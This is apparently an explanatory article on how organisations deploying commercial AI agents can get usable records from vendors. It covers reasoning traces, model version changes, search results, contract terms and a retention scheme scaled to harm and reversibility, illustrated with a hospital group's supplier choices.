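Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of their reasoning but no detailed records of tool use. For many agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. Some vendors may offer good logs to paying customers without describing them publicly.

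If the model's reasoning included several paragraphs on supplier D but the vendor shows only the summary "compared suppliers on cost", the deployer cannot recover the rest.

The model can also change without the deployer noticing. Nearly all the agents in the index depend on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, often supplied by a company other than the one selling the agent. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot can't foresee every use of its agents, and its customers can't inspect the model.

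The hospital group can detect some changes by rerunning a saved task every month. If the agent chose A in 27 of 30 runs last month and 12 of 30 this month, the difference is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points. Something has probably changed, though the test doesn't show whether it was the model, its instructions or a setting.

Search results can stay with the vendor too. If the vendor's servers run the searches and return only a finished report with links, as with Gemini Deep Research, the deployer's gateway has no record of the pages or the suppliers that the agent passed over.

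### Contract terms

A contract can fill some of these gaps. Mayer Brown advises banks to specify which data, tools and accounts an agent may use, and when it must stop and ask a person. The firm also suggests requiring vendors to report actions outside those limits, and using a formal change process for any expansion of the agent's access. Gunderson Dettmer recommends checking the terms on data retention, deletion and notice of third-party demands for the data.

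Applied to the records a deployer needs, this approach gives the following terms.

| Gap | Term to ask for | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Export of all reasoning and summaries that the product shows, together with the tool calls | Reasoning that the vendor never releases |
| Model version | The exact version recorded for each run; notice before it changes | The old model, once the vendor retires it |
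| Search results | Export of queries, results and the pages the agent read | Pages that the vendor didn't save |
| Unauthorised actions | A report of each one within a fixed time | Actions that the vendor didn't notice |
| Retention | Agreed deletion dates; a way to suspend deletion; notice of outside demands | Control over data that a court orders the vendor to keep |
| End of the contract | Time to export all records before the vendor closes the account | Records in a format that other software can't read |

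A single hospital group may have little power to change a large vendor's standard terms, but it can ask for the complete export of one real run before signing. If the export doesn't show which supplier pages the agent opened, the group can choose another product or use this one only for minor tasks.

### How much to keep for each task

How detailed the records are should depend on how much harm a wrong output could cause and how easily someone could undo it. The technology's sophistication is a poor guide. Mayer Brown cites the OCC's example of a simple agent with authority to start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

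The following scheme combines the two factors. The retention periods are suggestions, and a longer legal minimum would override them.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | A list of manufacturers to invite to a demonstration. Keep the instruction, links, model version and main assumptions for 90 days. | An email to 500 suppliers. Also keep the exact text, the recipients and the approval for one year. |
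| **Serious harm** | A large order that the group can cancel free of charge for 14 days. Keep a decision record for three years, and the full trace until three months after the cancellation period. | A signed contract for 1,000 pumps. Keep the decision record, the full trace and the sources until the contract and the period for legal claims have ended. |

The group can't always tell in advance which tasks will matter. A list made for an informal demonstration may become the shortlist for a purchase. One solution is to keep a full trace of every run for 30 days, with restricted access and as little personal data as possible, then delete whatever the scheme doesn't require.

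Anyone who uses an output for something more serious within those 30 days should be able to mark its trace for longer storage. Otherwise, only the shorter record remains after the 30 days, so the group should repeat the task with full recording before it relies on an old list for a purchase. A longer default period would cover more late complaints and changes of use, but it would also keep more personal data and more material that an opponent could demand.
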